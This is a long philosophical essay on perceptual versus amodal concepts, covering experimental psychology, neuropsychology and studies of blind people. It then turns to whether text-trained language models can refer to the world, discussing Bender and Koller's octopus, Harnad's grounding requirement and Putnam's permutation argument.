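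Prinz also suggests that people learn to label the world with words, and could think of a true sentence as a label for a fact. Haimovici takes this as an admission that thought requires amodal labels. That doesn't seem to follow, because someone could be skilled at labelling things with public words without having amodal labels in her head.

Martínez Manrique (2024) argues in *The Amodality of Language* that abstract concepts can't settle the dispute until we know more about how people process language. People learn many of these concepts through words, which are arbitrary symbols, but they also hear and see those words. He thinks babies are a better case for amodal concepts. If babies can reason about objects, agents and numbers before they learn any words, Prinz can't explain their reasoning by memories of words.

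### Convergence zones

So far the case for amodal symbols has relied on what Prinz's theory leaves out. In *Concept empiricism and the vehicles of thought*, Weiskopf argues that brains contain something that meets Prinz's own requirements for a concept but isn't perceptual. His main example is the convergence zone, proposed by the neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues. It is a group of neurons that receives signals from several earlier areas, such as those for sight and hearing, and sends signals back to them. The zone can later restore a pattern of activity that occurred in those areas. For example, it might restore the patterns for a dog's look and bark together.

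Convergence zones don't belong to any one sense, but they meet Prinz's condition that a thinker can activate a concept from within, because other parts of the brain can activate them without any outside stimulus. They also take part in categorising and drawing inferences, which Weiskopf regards as the central functions of concepts.

Weiskopf suggests that convergence zones may have a further role. Suppose someone's brain represents red, round, blue and square all at once. The list of features doesn't determine whether she is thinking of a red ball and a blue box or a blue ball and a red box. According to Damasio, convergence zones record which features go together. If so, they help turn a collection of features into a structured thought. Weiskopf admits that this interpretation is highly conjectural. If it is right, the amodal part of a thought does something that perceptual features can't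 do by themselves.

Prinz accepts that convergence zones may be amodal, but he denies that they are vehicles of thought. In his view they only "initiate and orchestrate cognitive activity" in the sensory areas, where the thinking takes place. Weiskopf replies that this assumes what Prinz has to prove. The zones and the sensory areas are both active when someone thinks, so Prinz needs an independent reason for counting only the sensory activity as the thought.

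Prinz might say that a convergence zone is a mechanism for producing representations, not a representation itself. Weiskopf doubts that being one rules out being the other. A program that infers "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P" could be said to represent a rule of logic implicitly, just by having a mechanism that follows it. A mechanism can also contain representations. For example, a convergence zone might contain an amodal symbol DOG whose function is to retrieve memories of dogs.

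Prinz's own kind of theory, a causal one, also makes it hard to deny that convergence zones represent. On causal theories, a perceptual state represents what reliably causes it, and a motor command represents the movement it reliably causes. A convergence zone reliably causes certain perceptual states, so it seems to represent something too. Prinz could reply that a representation must stand in for absent things, and that a zone never does this because it always works alongside the sensory states it produces. But motor commands also work alongside the movements they produce, so this requirement might rule them out as well.

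It is less clear what a convergence zone would represent. Weiskopf imagines someone who wonders whether dogs have spleens and calls up pictures from a television programme about vets. The state that controls this search has to find pictures of dogs, and he thinks it probably represents dogs as well. But a zone might represent only the memories it retrieves, just as a library's shelf mark leads to the right book without being about the book's subject. Weiskopf mentions this possibility, but he also suggests that a zone could borrow its content from those memories, as a child who has never seen an elephant can learn about elephants from pictures. In that case the zone would have its content by labelling.

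Martínez Manrique distinguishes the format in which people store a concept from the format in which they use it. Someone might store an amodal symbol for horses that only triggers perceptual memories of horses. He thinks such a symbol would matter little, because the thinking itself would use the memories. On his view, defenders of amodal symbols need to find mental processes that operate on the symbols and need not involve the senses. This is a fair demand of anyone who claims that we think mostly with amodal symbols. But it is stricter than necessary for showing that the symbols have a function, since selecting the right memories would be one.

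Prinz could also reply that the activity outside the sensory areas consists of copies of perceptual representations. Weiskopf thinks a copy must come from the original, share its content and have a similar format. A rough sketch of a treasure map can be a copy even without most of the decoration, but a written description of where the treasure lies is not, although it may contain the same information. If Prinz drops the format requirement, almost any representation of dogs derived from perception could count as a copy, including an amodal symbol. If he keeps it, he has to show that sensory formats recur throughout the areas involved in thinking, and Weiskopf finds no good evidence that they do.

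The claim that thought is perceptual comes in four strengths, and Weiskopf's objections don't affect them equally.

| Version of empiricism | Claim | Weiskopf's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Strong global | All thoughts consist entirely of perceptual representations | Probably false |
| Weak global | All thoughts consist partly of them | Among the most promising |
| Strong local | Some thoughts consist entirely of them | Not ruled out, but doubtful |
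| Weak local | Some thoughts consist partly of them | Among the most promising |

Prinz holds the strong global version. Weiskopf doubts even the strong local version because it is hard to isolate perceptual activity as the only vehicle of a thought. On both of the versions he favours, at least some thoughts are partly perceptual and partly amodal. If either is true, amodal representations play a role in those thoughts, and Prinz is wrong to call them idle there.

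### What makes a symbol perceptual?

All these arguments assume that we can tell perceptual representations from amodal ones. Aydede (1999), in *What makes perceptual symbols perceptual?*, argues that Barsalou's three attempts to draw this distinction all fail. Aydede also considers drawing it by the causal relations between symbols and what they represent, as a tracking account might suggest, but finds that this doesn't give Barsalou the distinction he wants. We would expect this if a picture of a dog and the symbol DOG can both refer to dogs by having the right causes.

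Haimovici (2018) tests three ways of distinguishing modal from amodal representations on one example, the representation of approximate number. People, including babies, can judge roughly how many things are in a group without counting, and so can pigeons, rats and monkeys. It is easier to tell 10 dots from 20 than from 12, and easier to tell 2 from 3 than 12 from 13.

One test classifies representations by the stimuli they respond to. A perceptual representation responds to one kind, such as light, and an amodal one responds to several. People judge the number of dots about as well as the number of sounds, so by this test their representations of number are amodal. But most concepts respond to words as well as to the things they are about, so nearly every concept would be amodal too. The test also fails to distinguish amodal representations from multimodal ones, which belong to several senses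 at once. Haimovici mentions an informal survey of what researchers meant by "amodal", and they turned out to mean "multimodal".

Another test for whether a representation is perceptual looks at its structure. On one leading model of approximate number, the brain adds a pulse of energy to a store for each item in a group, so the total grows with the number of items. The total corresponds both to the quantity and to the perceptual states that produced it, so it counts as perceptual by this test. Barsalou's original definition requires only correspondence to the perceptual states, although many later writers use correspondence to the thing represented. The later criterion is a poor guide, because some computers represent quantities by voltages that rise and fall with them, and nobody would call those voltages perceptual.

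Haimovici thinks the clearest test is whether a representation belongs to the neural systems for perceiving and acting. To apply it, we need to know where those systems end. Some neurons respond to particular numbers of things much as others respond to edges, so there might be a perceptual system for number, or number might belong to a broader one. Weiskopf raises a similar problem about the familiar senses. Prinz defines a sense partly by the one kind of physical input it responds to, but some cells in areas traditionally considered visual also respond to sounds. Researchers would also have to separate the systems that contain a thought from those that merely assist it, and Prinz and Weiskopf disagree about which of these convergence zones do.

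Some philosophers have responded by giving up the sharp distinction between amodal and perceptual symbols. *Amodal or perceptual symbol systems* (2004), a commentary on Barsalou, proposes a continuum from perceptual content to inferential content, on which symbols in between could have aspects of both. But this continuum arranges symbols by their content, whereas Prinz and Fodor disagree about vehicles. Raia (2023), in *An analysis of conceptual ambiguities in the debate*, traces the deadlock to faulty definitions of a perceptual representation, which he thinks allow each side to reinterpret the other's evidence in its own favour.

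Martínez Manrique keeps the distinction and uses number to defend amodal concepts. Newborns can match a group of objects they see with a series of sounds they hear, and he argues that they must use an abstract representation of number to do so. He denies that this representation is like a picture, with parts that stand for parts of what it represents. But by Haimovici's test of structure, approximate number counts as perceptual. Prinz's third step is that all detecting mechanisms are perceptual, and we can't tell whether that is true for number until someone settles what "perceptual" means.

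## Does the human mind use amodal symbols?

Prinz's theory is about human minds, so experiments on people should count for or against it. Psychologists have run many, although nobody has settled what "perceptual" means. Machery (2016), in *The amodal brain and the offloading hypothesis*, argues that psychologists don't need a definition, because some parts of the brain are perceptual on anyone's view, such as V4, which processes colour. If people use their visual system to think about the colour of a fire engine, V4 should be active when they do so. They should also find it harder to think about a sound straight afterwards, because they have to switch to a different system. Machery admits that each test is open to dispute on its own, and he relies on agreement among them.

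### Switching between the senses

In tasks that mix lights, tones and touches, people respond more slowly to a tone after a light than after another tone. In *Verifying Different Modality Properties for Concepts Produces Switching Costs*, Pecher, Zeelenberg and Barsalou (2003) reasoned that if people think with stored perceptual states, they should show a similar delay when their thoughts switch from one sense to another.

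In the first experiment, 64 volunteers read statements such as "BLENDER can be LOUD" and pressed a key to say whether each was usually true. They saw only words, and nobody told them to imagine anything. The previous statement was sometimes about the same sense, such as "LEAVES can be RUSTLING", and sometimes about a different one, such as "CRANBERRIES can be TART". Half of the volunteers saw each statement all at once. They took 1,124 milliseconds on average after a statement about the same sense and 1,153 after one about a different sense, which is 29 milliseconds longer. The others saw "BLENDER" about a quarter of a second before "LOUD", and they took 20 milliseconds longer when the sense changed.

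A second experiment, with 88 volunteers, tested whether amodal symbols could explain the delay. The symbols for "loud" and "rustling" might be linked, so that using one makes the other easier to use. If such links caused the delay, pairs of words that people strongly associate, such as "spotless" and "clean", should have produced a large effect. They made a difference of only 1 millisecond, while switching between senses added 41 milliseconds.

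This is good evidence that people's knowledge of properties is organised by sense, but weaker evidence about its format. Pecher and colleagues explain the delay as the result of attention having to move from one sense to another. But someone with an amodal symbol for loudness might also turn her attention to hearing whenever she used it. The effect was also uneven. The experiment was run four times, including one unpublished run, and in three of the four, people responded faster to touch properties after a switch. Pecher and colleagues attribute this to noisy data and the small number of properties for each sense.

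Other experiments show that people's responses depend on how particular things look. *Grounding conceptual knowledge in modality-specific systems* (Barsalou, Simmons and colleagues, 2003) reviews several of them. After reading about someone pounding a nail into a wall, people respond faster to a horizontal nail than to a vertical one. If the nail is pounded into the floor, they respond faster to the vertical one. People also confirm more quickly that a pony has a mane if they have just confirmed it for a horse than if they have just confirmed it for a lion, whose mane looks different. A single amodal symbol for manes would not explain this. A defender of amodal symbols could add further symbols for the shapes of manes and the directions of nails, but Barsalou and colleagues know of no amodal theory that predicted such results.

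### Sentences and movements

In 2002 Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported that understanding a sentence about a movement affects how quickly people can move. Participants judged whether sentences made sense, and answered by moving a hand towards or away from their body. They answered faster when their movement matched the direction of the action in the sentence, for example when they moved towards themselves after reading "Art handed you the pen". In the first experiment, with 35 participants, this action-sentence compatibility effect was 155 milliseconds, and the average response time was about 1,766 milliseconds. The usual explanation was that people understand the sentence partly by simulating the action, which prepares them to make the same movement.

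The effect became one of the best-known arguments that people think with the systems they use for perceiving and acting. Other researchers reported similar effects, but some could not reproduce it. Eventually researchers at 18 laboratories, including Glenberg and Kaschak, tested one version of it using a method they had published in advance. They agreed beforehand to treat an effect of less than 50 milliseconds as negligible. *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (Morey, Kaschak and colleagues, 2021) reports the results for 1,278 participants.

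None of the laboratories found a reliable effect. When native speakers of English heard a sentence about an action towards them, they took 1,928 milliseconds on average to begin moving towards themselves and 1,929 to begin moving away. For sentences about an action away from them, the averages were 1,941 and 1,942.

The consensus paper *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels* points out that in almost every laboratory the participants seemed to fall into two clusters, one showing the expected effect and one the reverse. It also calls the procedure complex because the direction of the answer could change from one sentence to the next. But the clusters may simply come from differences among the sentences. Each participant heard a given sentence in only one version and answered it in only one direction, so a few slow sentences could raise the effect for some participants and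 lower it for others. Morey and colleagues did find signs that these differences made the results less reliable.

Even a real effect might not have shown much about how people understand sentences. *Sentence-based mental simulations* suggests that participants could have been reacting to single phrases near the end of the sentence, such as "to you", rather than to its whole meaning.

The failure removes a well-known piece of evidence for perceptual formats, but it doesn't support amodal symbols, because the experiment did not test for them. Morey and colleagues also warn against concluding too much from it, since other methods, including brain imaging and experiments in which people turn a knob, have linked language to movement.

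### Damage to the brain

Machery thinks the best general evidence for amodal concepts comes from semantic dementia, in which tissue around the front of both temporal lobes degenerates and patients gradually lose their knowledge of what things are. According to Machery, patients lose all their knowledge of particular things. Someone who loses their knowledge of dogs no longer knows how dogs look, sound or feel. If that knowledge consisted of visual memories in one part of the brain and memories of barking in another, damage to one part should instead destroy one kind of memory for everything. A patient might then forget how dogs, apples and hammers look but remember how they sound.

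Many researchers conclude that the front of the temporal lobes contains a "hub" that combines information from different sensory areas. A hub could contain an amodal symbol for dogs, and losing that symbol would have the effects that Machery describes. But Barsalou (2016), in *On Staying Grounded and Avoiding Quixotic Dead Ends*, holds that such areas compress information from several senses without converting it into arbitrary symbols. If the brain needs the compressed version to retrieve its memories of dogs, then losing it would also make a person lose access to the look and the bark at the same time. Semantic dementia is therefore good evidence that knowledge depends on something that belongs to no single sense, but it doesn't show whether that thing is arbitrary, as an amodal symbol is by Barsalou's definition.

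Machery also cites patients with apraxia, who have trouble using objects such as tools. If thinking of a hammer meant mentally re-enacting its use, these patients should have trouble recognising hammers too. But some of them recognise objects they can't use, and other patients can use objects they don't recognise.

Barsalou replies that people often know the same thing in more than one way. A patient who can no longer simulate hammering may still recognise a hammer by sight, or rely on what she knows about hammers in words. He accepts that severe damage to a sense should have some effect on the concepts that rely on it. But a fair test would have to rule out every way patients might compensate and be sensitive enough to detect small losses. This demand is reasonable, but it makes perceptual theories harder to refute, a fault he had earlier found in amodal theories.

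### From touch to sight

In the seventeenth century William Molyneux asked Locke about a man born blind who has learned to tell a cube from a sphere by touch. If he gained his sight, could he tell which was which just by looking? Locke thought not. But if touch and sight both feed into an inborn amodal code for shape, we might expect the man to succeed.

An experiment with babies seemed to provide evidence for a code shared by the senses. In 1979 Andrew Meltzoff and Richard Borton let month-old babies suck a dummy that was either smooth or knobbly, without seeing it. The babies then looked longer at the shape they had felt. Prinz answers that this doesn't require a common code, because the brain might have rules that map states of touch directly onto states of sight, just as a translator can go from French to English without using a third language. Matching every sense directly with every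 other would take many rules, since five senses make ten pairs, while a common code would need only five connections. But few properties are available to all the senses, so Prinz may not need many rules. Other researchers have also found the results with babies hard to reproduce.

Project Prakash, which finds and treats blind children in India, let researchers test something close to Molyneux's case. Five patients aged 8 to 17 had been blind since birth because of cataracts or clouded corneas. Before surgery they could tell light from dark but could not make out shapes. Within two days of surgery on the first eye, researchers gave them one shape from a children's set and asked them to pick it out from a pair. Patients were right 98 per cent of the time when they felt both the sample and the pair, and 92 per cent when they saw both. When they felt the sample and had to find it by sight, they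 were right 58 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

This suggests that Locke was right. But the patients may not yet have been able to see solid shapes properly. They could have matched one seen shape to another by comparing flat outlines, which may not be enough to match a seen shape to a felt one. The researchers doubted this explanation because three patients did much better when retested with new shapes, one patient only five days later, and learning to see solid objects seems to take months. The rapid improvement fits Prinz's view, since the patients could have learned rules for getting from touch to sight, but they could equally have learned to translate sight into an amodal code that touch already used. The experiment is evidence against a code that works for both senses from the first moment of sight, but it doesn't show whether people have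 one later.

Machery finds the case for a common code stronger for number. Newborns can match sounds to objects by number at only two days old, which leaves little time for learning rules. People can also add the number of dots in a display to the number of tones in a sequence about as well as they can add two sets of dots. A critic could say that the babies use a perceptual system that serves several senses. Machery replies that perceptual theories can then no longer be called simpler, because they need extra systems that do what amodal ones would do.

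### By-product, aid or part of the thought?

Thinking about something often activates brain areas involved in perceiving it. For example, thinking about the colours of objects activates an area near V4. Barsalou and colleagues take this as support for perceptual theories, but they acknowledge other explanations, including amodal symbols located near the sensory areas.

Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza have suggested that the sensory activity may be a by-product of thinking that happens elsewhere. Reading the word "lemon" might make someone's mouth water, but the saliva isn't part of her understanding of the word. Machery describes a similar case, in which areas towards the back of the parietal lobe that help people handle objects become active when people name tools, yet patients with damage there can still name them. Mahon thinks activity may start in conceptual areas and then spread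 to sensory ones if the context requires it. In a passage that Barsalou quotes, Mahon says the mind must have "something like a clutch", which lets thinking go on without engaging the body and the senses.

Machery doubts that by-products can explain all the evidence, because perceptual details sometimes affect how well people do a task. When people solve equations, for example, they rely partly on how the symbols are laid out on the page. He therefore proposes the offloading hypothesis, on which concepts are amodal but people often hand a task over to their perceptual systems. They might do this when their concepts lack some detail or when perception is quicker. If someone asks Anna whether a beagle's ears reach below its jaw, her symbol for beagles may not contain the answer, so she pictures one.

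Offloading would explain why researchers keep finding both kinds of evidence, but so far the hypothesis fits almost any result, because one can say that people offloaded a task whenever it shows effects of perception and didn't otherwise. Machery acknowledges that researchers still have to work out when people offload and whether they do it automatically or by choice. Until they can predict this, it is hard to tell Anna's case from one in which the picture was her concept all along.

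Barsalou considers the amodal hypothesis a dead end. He objects that defenders of amodal concepts treat their view as the default and count every failed prediction of a perceptual theory as evidence for it. He calls amodal concepts "black holes in conceptual space" because their defenders say very little about what they are or how the brain uses them. Some researchers look for amodal concepts by finding brain areas that respond both to the word "dog" and to a picture of a dog. Barsalou points out that the word and the picture could both call up the same visual memory of how dogs move. He also finds it odd that defenders now place some amodal symbols within the brain's pathways for seeing and acting, since he would have expected them to lie well away from the sensory areas.

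These are good objections, but Barsalou's position has become moderate. He says that sensory and motor states are not enough to explain concepts, and that none of the contributors to the journal issue he was reviewing thought they were. His theory also includes representations that compress information from several senses, as well as knowledge of how people use words. He rejects only symbols that are both arbitrary and able to support thought without the senses. Prinz makes the stronger claim that thoughts consist entirely of perceptual copies, and the experiments give it little support.

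A single thought may use both modal and amodal representations. Rupert (2011) argues in *Embodiment, Consciousness, and the Massively Representational Mind* that the brain represents most things many times over, in sensory and motor areas and elsewhere. In one of his examples, a device presses one or two points against a person's arm, and she is better at telling how many there are if she can see her arm, even though she can't see the points. Rupert thinks seeing the arm activates another representation of the same patch of skin, which helps the first. Thinking with words for sounds might similarly use auditory representations alongside amodal ones, in which case it would be faster when hearing was already engaged.

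Machery makes the related objection that positing both an amodal and a perceptual concept of cats in people is uneconomical. Prinz's argument against amodal symbols also depended on economy. If Rupert is right about how much the brain duplicates, economy is a poor guide to what the brain contains.

### What people born blind know about appearance

People born blind know that colours can be perceived only with the eyes, and that orange is more like red than like blue. Locke had thought that a blind man who learned that marigolds are yellow might take "yellow" to describe their texture. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked how far blind people's knowledge of appearance extends and where it comes from. They tested 20 people who were blind from birth, 20 sighted people in the laboratory and 35 sighted people online.

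In the main task, blind participants and the sighted laboratory group sorted cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, skin texture and colour. Kim and colleagues measured how closely the two groups agreed about which animals belonged together. They also scored how easy each feature was to put into words, giving a higher score if sighted people used few words for it and tended to choose the same ones.

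| Feature | How easy to put into words | Agreement between blind and sighted groups (1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 |

The blind participants did worst on colour, though it was the easiest feature to describe and they should have done best on it if they mainly memorised what others told them. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people infer most of what they know about an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers, but not that its breast is red. When sorting by colour, the blind participants tended to put related animals together, but the sighted participants did not.

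*Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors* (Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis, 2019) points to a different reason for the poor result on colour. Even when a colour is easy to name, people may not mention it. Sighted people have little reason to tell each other that pigs are pink, so blind people may seldom hear it. If so, the result shows less about how blind people learn than about what others tell them.

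Blind people may also know an object's colour but make little use of it. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, most participants in an earlier study named the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately, but they did not use colour to sort them into groups. Kim and colleagues found that blind and sighted participants ranked animals by size in almost the same order on average, but individual blind participants agreed less with the online group's ranking, and only the sighted judged bears to be bigger than cows. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences in Blind and Sighted* reports that blind people shared much of what sighted people knew, but listed fewer perceptual features for animals and were less likely to produce a gesture for them.

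Brain imaging suggests that sighted people store knowledge of colour in two ways. *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (2020) compared sighted people with people who had been blind from birth or early childhood. Some regions supported knowledge of colour only in the sighted, while a region in the upper part of the left anterior temporal lobe supported it in both groups. Lu, Wang and Bi (2023), in *Object color knowledge representation in the brain of color-blind*, identify one of the sighted-only regions as the posterior fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain. *Dual coding of knowledge in the human brain* defends the view that the knowledge stored in the sighted-only regions comes from the senses and the knowledge stored in the shared region comes from language.

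The second store is the best candidate here for something amodal, since it can't consist of memories of seeing colours. Prinz could still say it consists of memories of words, but words are as arbitrary as amodal symbols.

The two stores may not be independent. Scimex's *Language shapes how visual knowledge is stored in the brain* describes a study of 33 stroke patients and 35 people without strokes. Patients with stronger connections between language areas and visual areas had clearer representations of objects' colours in the visual areas and did better on tests of what colours things are. If the connections caused the difference, the knowledge sighted people store in visual areas depends partly on language.

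Comparisons between blind and sighted brains need care, because a blind person's visual areas may take on other functions. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* notes that these areas respond to language in blind people. Activity there is therefore not always a sign of visual imagery. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* found that people born blind develop networks specialised for living things, although they judge the similarity of birds differently from sighted people. The specialisation therefore can't come from vision.

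### Learning about colour from words

In an interview with the Harvard Gazette (2019), Caramazza compares how a blind person learns about red with how everyone learns about quarks or justice, through descriptions and hearing people use the word. People can think about quarks even though nobody has seen one.

Both accounts of content can explain how a blind person's symbol RED could be about red. On the tracking account, red things affect her symbol through other people. When a friend sees a red coat and mentions its colour, the remark activates RED. On the labelling account, she can build the symbol from others she already has, perhaps starting with "a property of surfaces that people detect with their eyes". Either way, she can think about a visible property without a stored copy of any visual experience. Her ignorance of some animals' colours doesn't count against this, because someone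 can be wrong about the colour of a hippopotamus and still be thinking about its colour.

This doesn't show that language could supply content to a system with no senses at all, because the blind participants could hear and touch. They had handled fur and feathers, knew some animals at first hand, and had learned to talk among people who were dealing with the same objects. When they worked out what a robin was like from the fact that it was a bird, they relied on words whose meanings they already knew.

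They were therefore like Harnad's learner, who already has a first language, whereas a text-only model has none. Comparing blind and sighted people shows what happens when one sense is missing and the others can compensate, but not what happens when there are no other senses to do so. A blind woman who hears that elephants are grey already knows what a surface is, and can ask a friend which of her coats is the same colour.

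## Does training on text alone rule out reference to the world?

A text-only model has no senses and no first language to fall back on, so several writers conclude that nothing inside it can be about anything beyond text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes researchers as still "deeply divided" over whether language models understand what they read and write. Reference is narrower than understanding, but arguments that models don't understand usually start from the claim that their words have no connection to the world.

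### The octopus

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who message each other through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and at first knows no English, but it is good at noticing which signals tend to follow which. Once it can predict how one islander will reply to the other, it cuts the cable and takes over one side of the conversation.

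The octopus handles small talk well. When the remaining islander describes a catapult she has built for coconuts, it sends the kind of congratulations that usually follow such news. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus would be unable to help her, because it doesn't know what bears and sticks are.

Their argument assumes that meaning is a relation between linguistic forms, such as marks or sounds, and something outside language, chiefly what speakers intend to communicate. The octopus receives only the forms, so it never observes the other side of the relation it would have to learn. They conclude that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test" because it can't connect its utterances to the world (quoted in Chalmers 2023, *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*). *Agentic Large Language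 Models* explains that, on their view, making the system larger doesn't help.

The prediction about the bear looks weaker than it did in 2020. Language models can now give sensible advice about bears, partly because people have written a great deal about them, whereas the octopus overheard only two people. Bender and Koller could ask for a more sensitive test. Even a good answer wouldn't refute their premise, since they could say that the model had produced the right forms without grasping what they meant.

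A better reply is that text carries information about the world, because what people write depends partly on how things are. A learner with enough text can therefore find out a lot about things it never encounters. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) deny that models refer to anything, but they accept this point in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*. They note that words for causally related things tend to occur together, and that the way people use words reflects how they classify things.

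*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) makes part of this reply precise. One sentence entails another if the first can't be true unless the second is. Someone who has written that a beagle barked has little reason to add that a dog barked, so entailments affect which sentences people put together. The paper proves that some pattern in the probabilities of texts matches entailment exactly if and only if what people say depends on meaning at all, which is a very weak condition. The proof concerns a model that has learned those probabilities perfectly, and a real model might not learn the pattern even if it exists.

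So the octopus might learn which of the islanders' messages follow from which. It might even learn that coconuts fall and that bears are dangerous, if it could already think about coconuts and bears. The traces show that text contains information about the world, but they don't settle whether the octopus's inner states are about coconuts or only about signals in a cable. Bender and Koller haven't shown that those states aren't about coconuts, either. The islander writes "coconut" because she has seen coconuts, so the octopus does have a link, though an indirect one, to something outside language. Their premise requires some such link, and they need a further reason for saying that this one is the wrong kind.

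### Harnad's bottom-up requirement

Harnad thinks the link between words and the world must run through the learner's own senses and actions. He defends this view in *Language Writ Large* (2024) through a long dialogue with GPT-4, whose abilities he admits surprise him.

Harnad distinguishes direct grounding, in which someone learns a category by trial and error, from indirect grounding, in which she learns it from a definition. A definition helps only a learner who has already grounded the words in it, so all indirect grounding rests on direct grounding. Harnad answered GPT-4's statement that it lacked direct grounding by telling it that it lacked indirect grounding too, since it had no grounded words for definitions to build on.

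Harnad applies the grounding requirement only to words that have referents, such as "cat", which he estimates make up at least 95 per cent of the vocabulary. A word like "if" has rules of use but no referent, so it needs no grounding.

In his 2025 comment on Floridi and colleagues, Harnad adds that a camera wouldn't be enough, because the learner has to be able to act on things as well as sense them. His standard is a robot that nobody could tell apart from a person by its conversation or its dealings with objects. Such a robot could learn enough categories directly to make up a grounding set, while a language model hasn't learned enough that way for even one. He thinks the model does well because it recombines sentences by people whose words are grounded, and he compares its training text to a superhuman collection of crib notes.

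Harnad is right that definitions can't be the source of all content. He describes how people probably connect their first words to things and calls this the only way, but the circularity of dictionaries doesn't rule out others. The frog's prey detector is a difficult case for him because, on the function-based theories, it represents flies, or at least small dark moving things, although no frog acquired it by trial and error.

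Harnad might answer that natural selection supplied the trials and the errors. If so, a state can get its content from a history of correction that its owner never went through, and training a language model is also a history of correction. He would presumably say that training provides the wrong sort of correction. When a model predicts "cat" and the text has "dog", it has made a mistake about a word, and it suffers no consequences from any dog. This is a real difference between a language model and a frog, but how much it matters depends on whether whatever makes a word the right prediction can also help determine what the model's states are about.

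### Text that people have already grounded

Floridi and colleagues argue that models get round the grounding problem without solving it. They compare two routes from a person's question to claims about the world. On the human route, the person consults reliable writing and interprets it. On the model's route, the person prompts a trained model and interprets its output. Their diagram also has an arrow for experience, which runs directly from people to the world. The model's route doesn't include that arrow, and the user's interpretation turns the model's output into claims about the world.

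On Floridi and colleagues' account, a model learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France", not that Paris is the capital of France. People can mention a sentence or use it to make a claim that is true or false, but a model only ever mentions sentences. It detects regularities in how people describe the world, and any success it has depends on its human sources having connected those descriptions to things.

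Harnad accepts that models depend on other people's grounding in this way, but he prefers to call it "cheating". He also thinks grounding requires the ability to do things with the objects that words refer to, and that the experience arrow is a poor substitute for this ability.

People often rely on the same sort of material, which is a problem for this argument. According to Floridi and colleagues, one way someone might connect the word "Paris" to the city is by reading documents by people who already have the connection. Someone in Lima who has only read about Paris can still wonder how large it is. Her thought refers to Paris by way of other people's words, so relying on such words can't by itself prevent reference.

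Floridi and colleagues also point out that the reader in Lima has seen other cities and belongs to a community whose members can ask her to justify what she says. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom in holding that having a concept involves making commitments and answering for them, which a model can't do. If that is right, though, the frog's brain state has no content, since nobody holds a frog to account. A defender of the tracking account would take that as a reason to reject Brandom's requirement, at least for simple states.

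Floridi and colleagues also apply the argument beyond text. They deny that cameras or robot arms would give a system grounding, because it would still be processing image files and sensor readings without the experience that people have. But a human brain also processes signals, such as those from the retina. If processing signals prevents a robot's states from referring to the world, it is unclear why it doesn't prevent ours from doing so, unless conscious experience makes the difference. Appealing to experience would bring back Searle's question about understanding, but it would not show that an unconscious system's states are about nothing.

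They also say that if a state inside a model did track something in the world, it would do so only derivatively, because the connection would come from the people who wrote the text. The connection may come from them, but a symbol can inherit its content without needing an interpreter, as "zebra" does in Harnad's robot. The printed answer on a screen does seem to depend on its reader, as a page in a book does, but the vectors inside the model affect what it prints whether or not anyone interprets them.

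Finally, Floridi and colleagues connect the lack of grounding to hallucination, in which a model makes unsupported claims. For a question asked in a given situation, let *H* be the set of claims that a suitably idealised person could draw from reliable sources, and let *M* be the set of claims that users read into the model's answer. The model is sound if *M* is a subset of *H*, and it hallucinates otherwise. They think hallucinations are inevitable because a model has no independent access to the facts, so it can't check whether a plausible sentence is true.

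This definition is useful for measuring reliability but is a poor guide to whether a model's outputs refer to the world. Suppose an online shop's chatbot correctly answers a coding question from its general training. The definition counts that answer as a hallucination because the shop's documents don't cover code. And if a model outputs "The Eiffel Tower is in Berlin", the claim is false only if it is about the Eiffel Tower. Floridi and colleagues can reply that the user supplies that subject matter, but then the mistake gives no evidence either way about the model's own states. On the tracking account, we should expect a state with content to be false occasionally.

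### Swapping the cat and the dog

An older argument is a problem for any attempt to derive reference from relations among symbols. The philosopher Hilary Putnam developed it in the late 1970s against metaphysical realism, the view that the world is as it is regardless of how people think about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, he argued that a realist must accept one of two absurdities, either that a theory could pass every conceivable test and still be false, or that a word as clear as "cat" is massively indeterminate.

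A tiny language is enough to show the basic idea. On one interpretation, "Tom" names a cat, "Rex" names a dog, and "barks" is true only of the dog. A second interpretation swaps the two animals throughout.

| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Tom" | the cat | the dog |
| "Rex" | the dog | the cat |
| "barks" | true of the dog only | true of the cat only |
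| "Rex barks" | true | true |
| "Tom barks" | false | false |
| "Something barks" | true | true |
| "Everything barks" | false | false |

"Rex barks" is true if "barks" applies to whatever "Rex" names. On the ordinary interpretation, "Rex" names the dog and "barks" applies to it; on the swapped interpretation, "Rex" names the cat, but "barks" now applies to the cat, so the sentence is still true. The same reasoning works for any number of objects and any way of shuffling them. If *s*(*x*) is the object that takes the place of *x*, then a name that stood for *x* now stands for *s*(*x*), and a predicate that applied to *x* now applies to *s*(*x*). So *s*(*x*) satisfies the reinterpreted predicate exactly when *x* satisfied the original one. Longer sentences built with "not", "and" or "everything" also keep their truth values, because these depend on the truth of the simpler sentences and on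 the number of objects, which shuffling doesn't change.

Adding more sentences doesn't rule out the swap. If someone adds "Tom is a cat", the swap reinterprets "cat" so that it applies to the dog. A learner could know every true sentence in the language, and which sentences entail which, and still have no basis for choosing between the two interpretations, because the swap changes neither. The proof about entailment and the octopus therefore gives only limited support to the view that text can fix reference.

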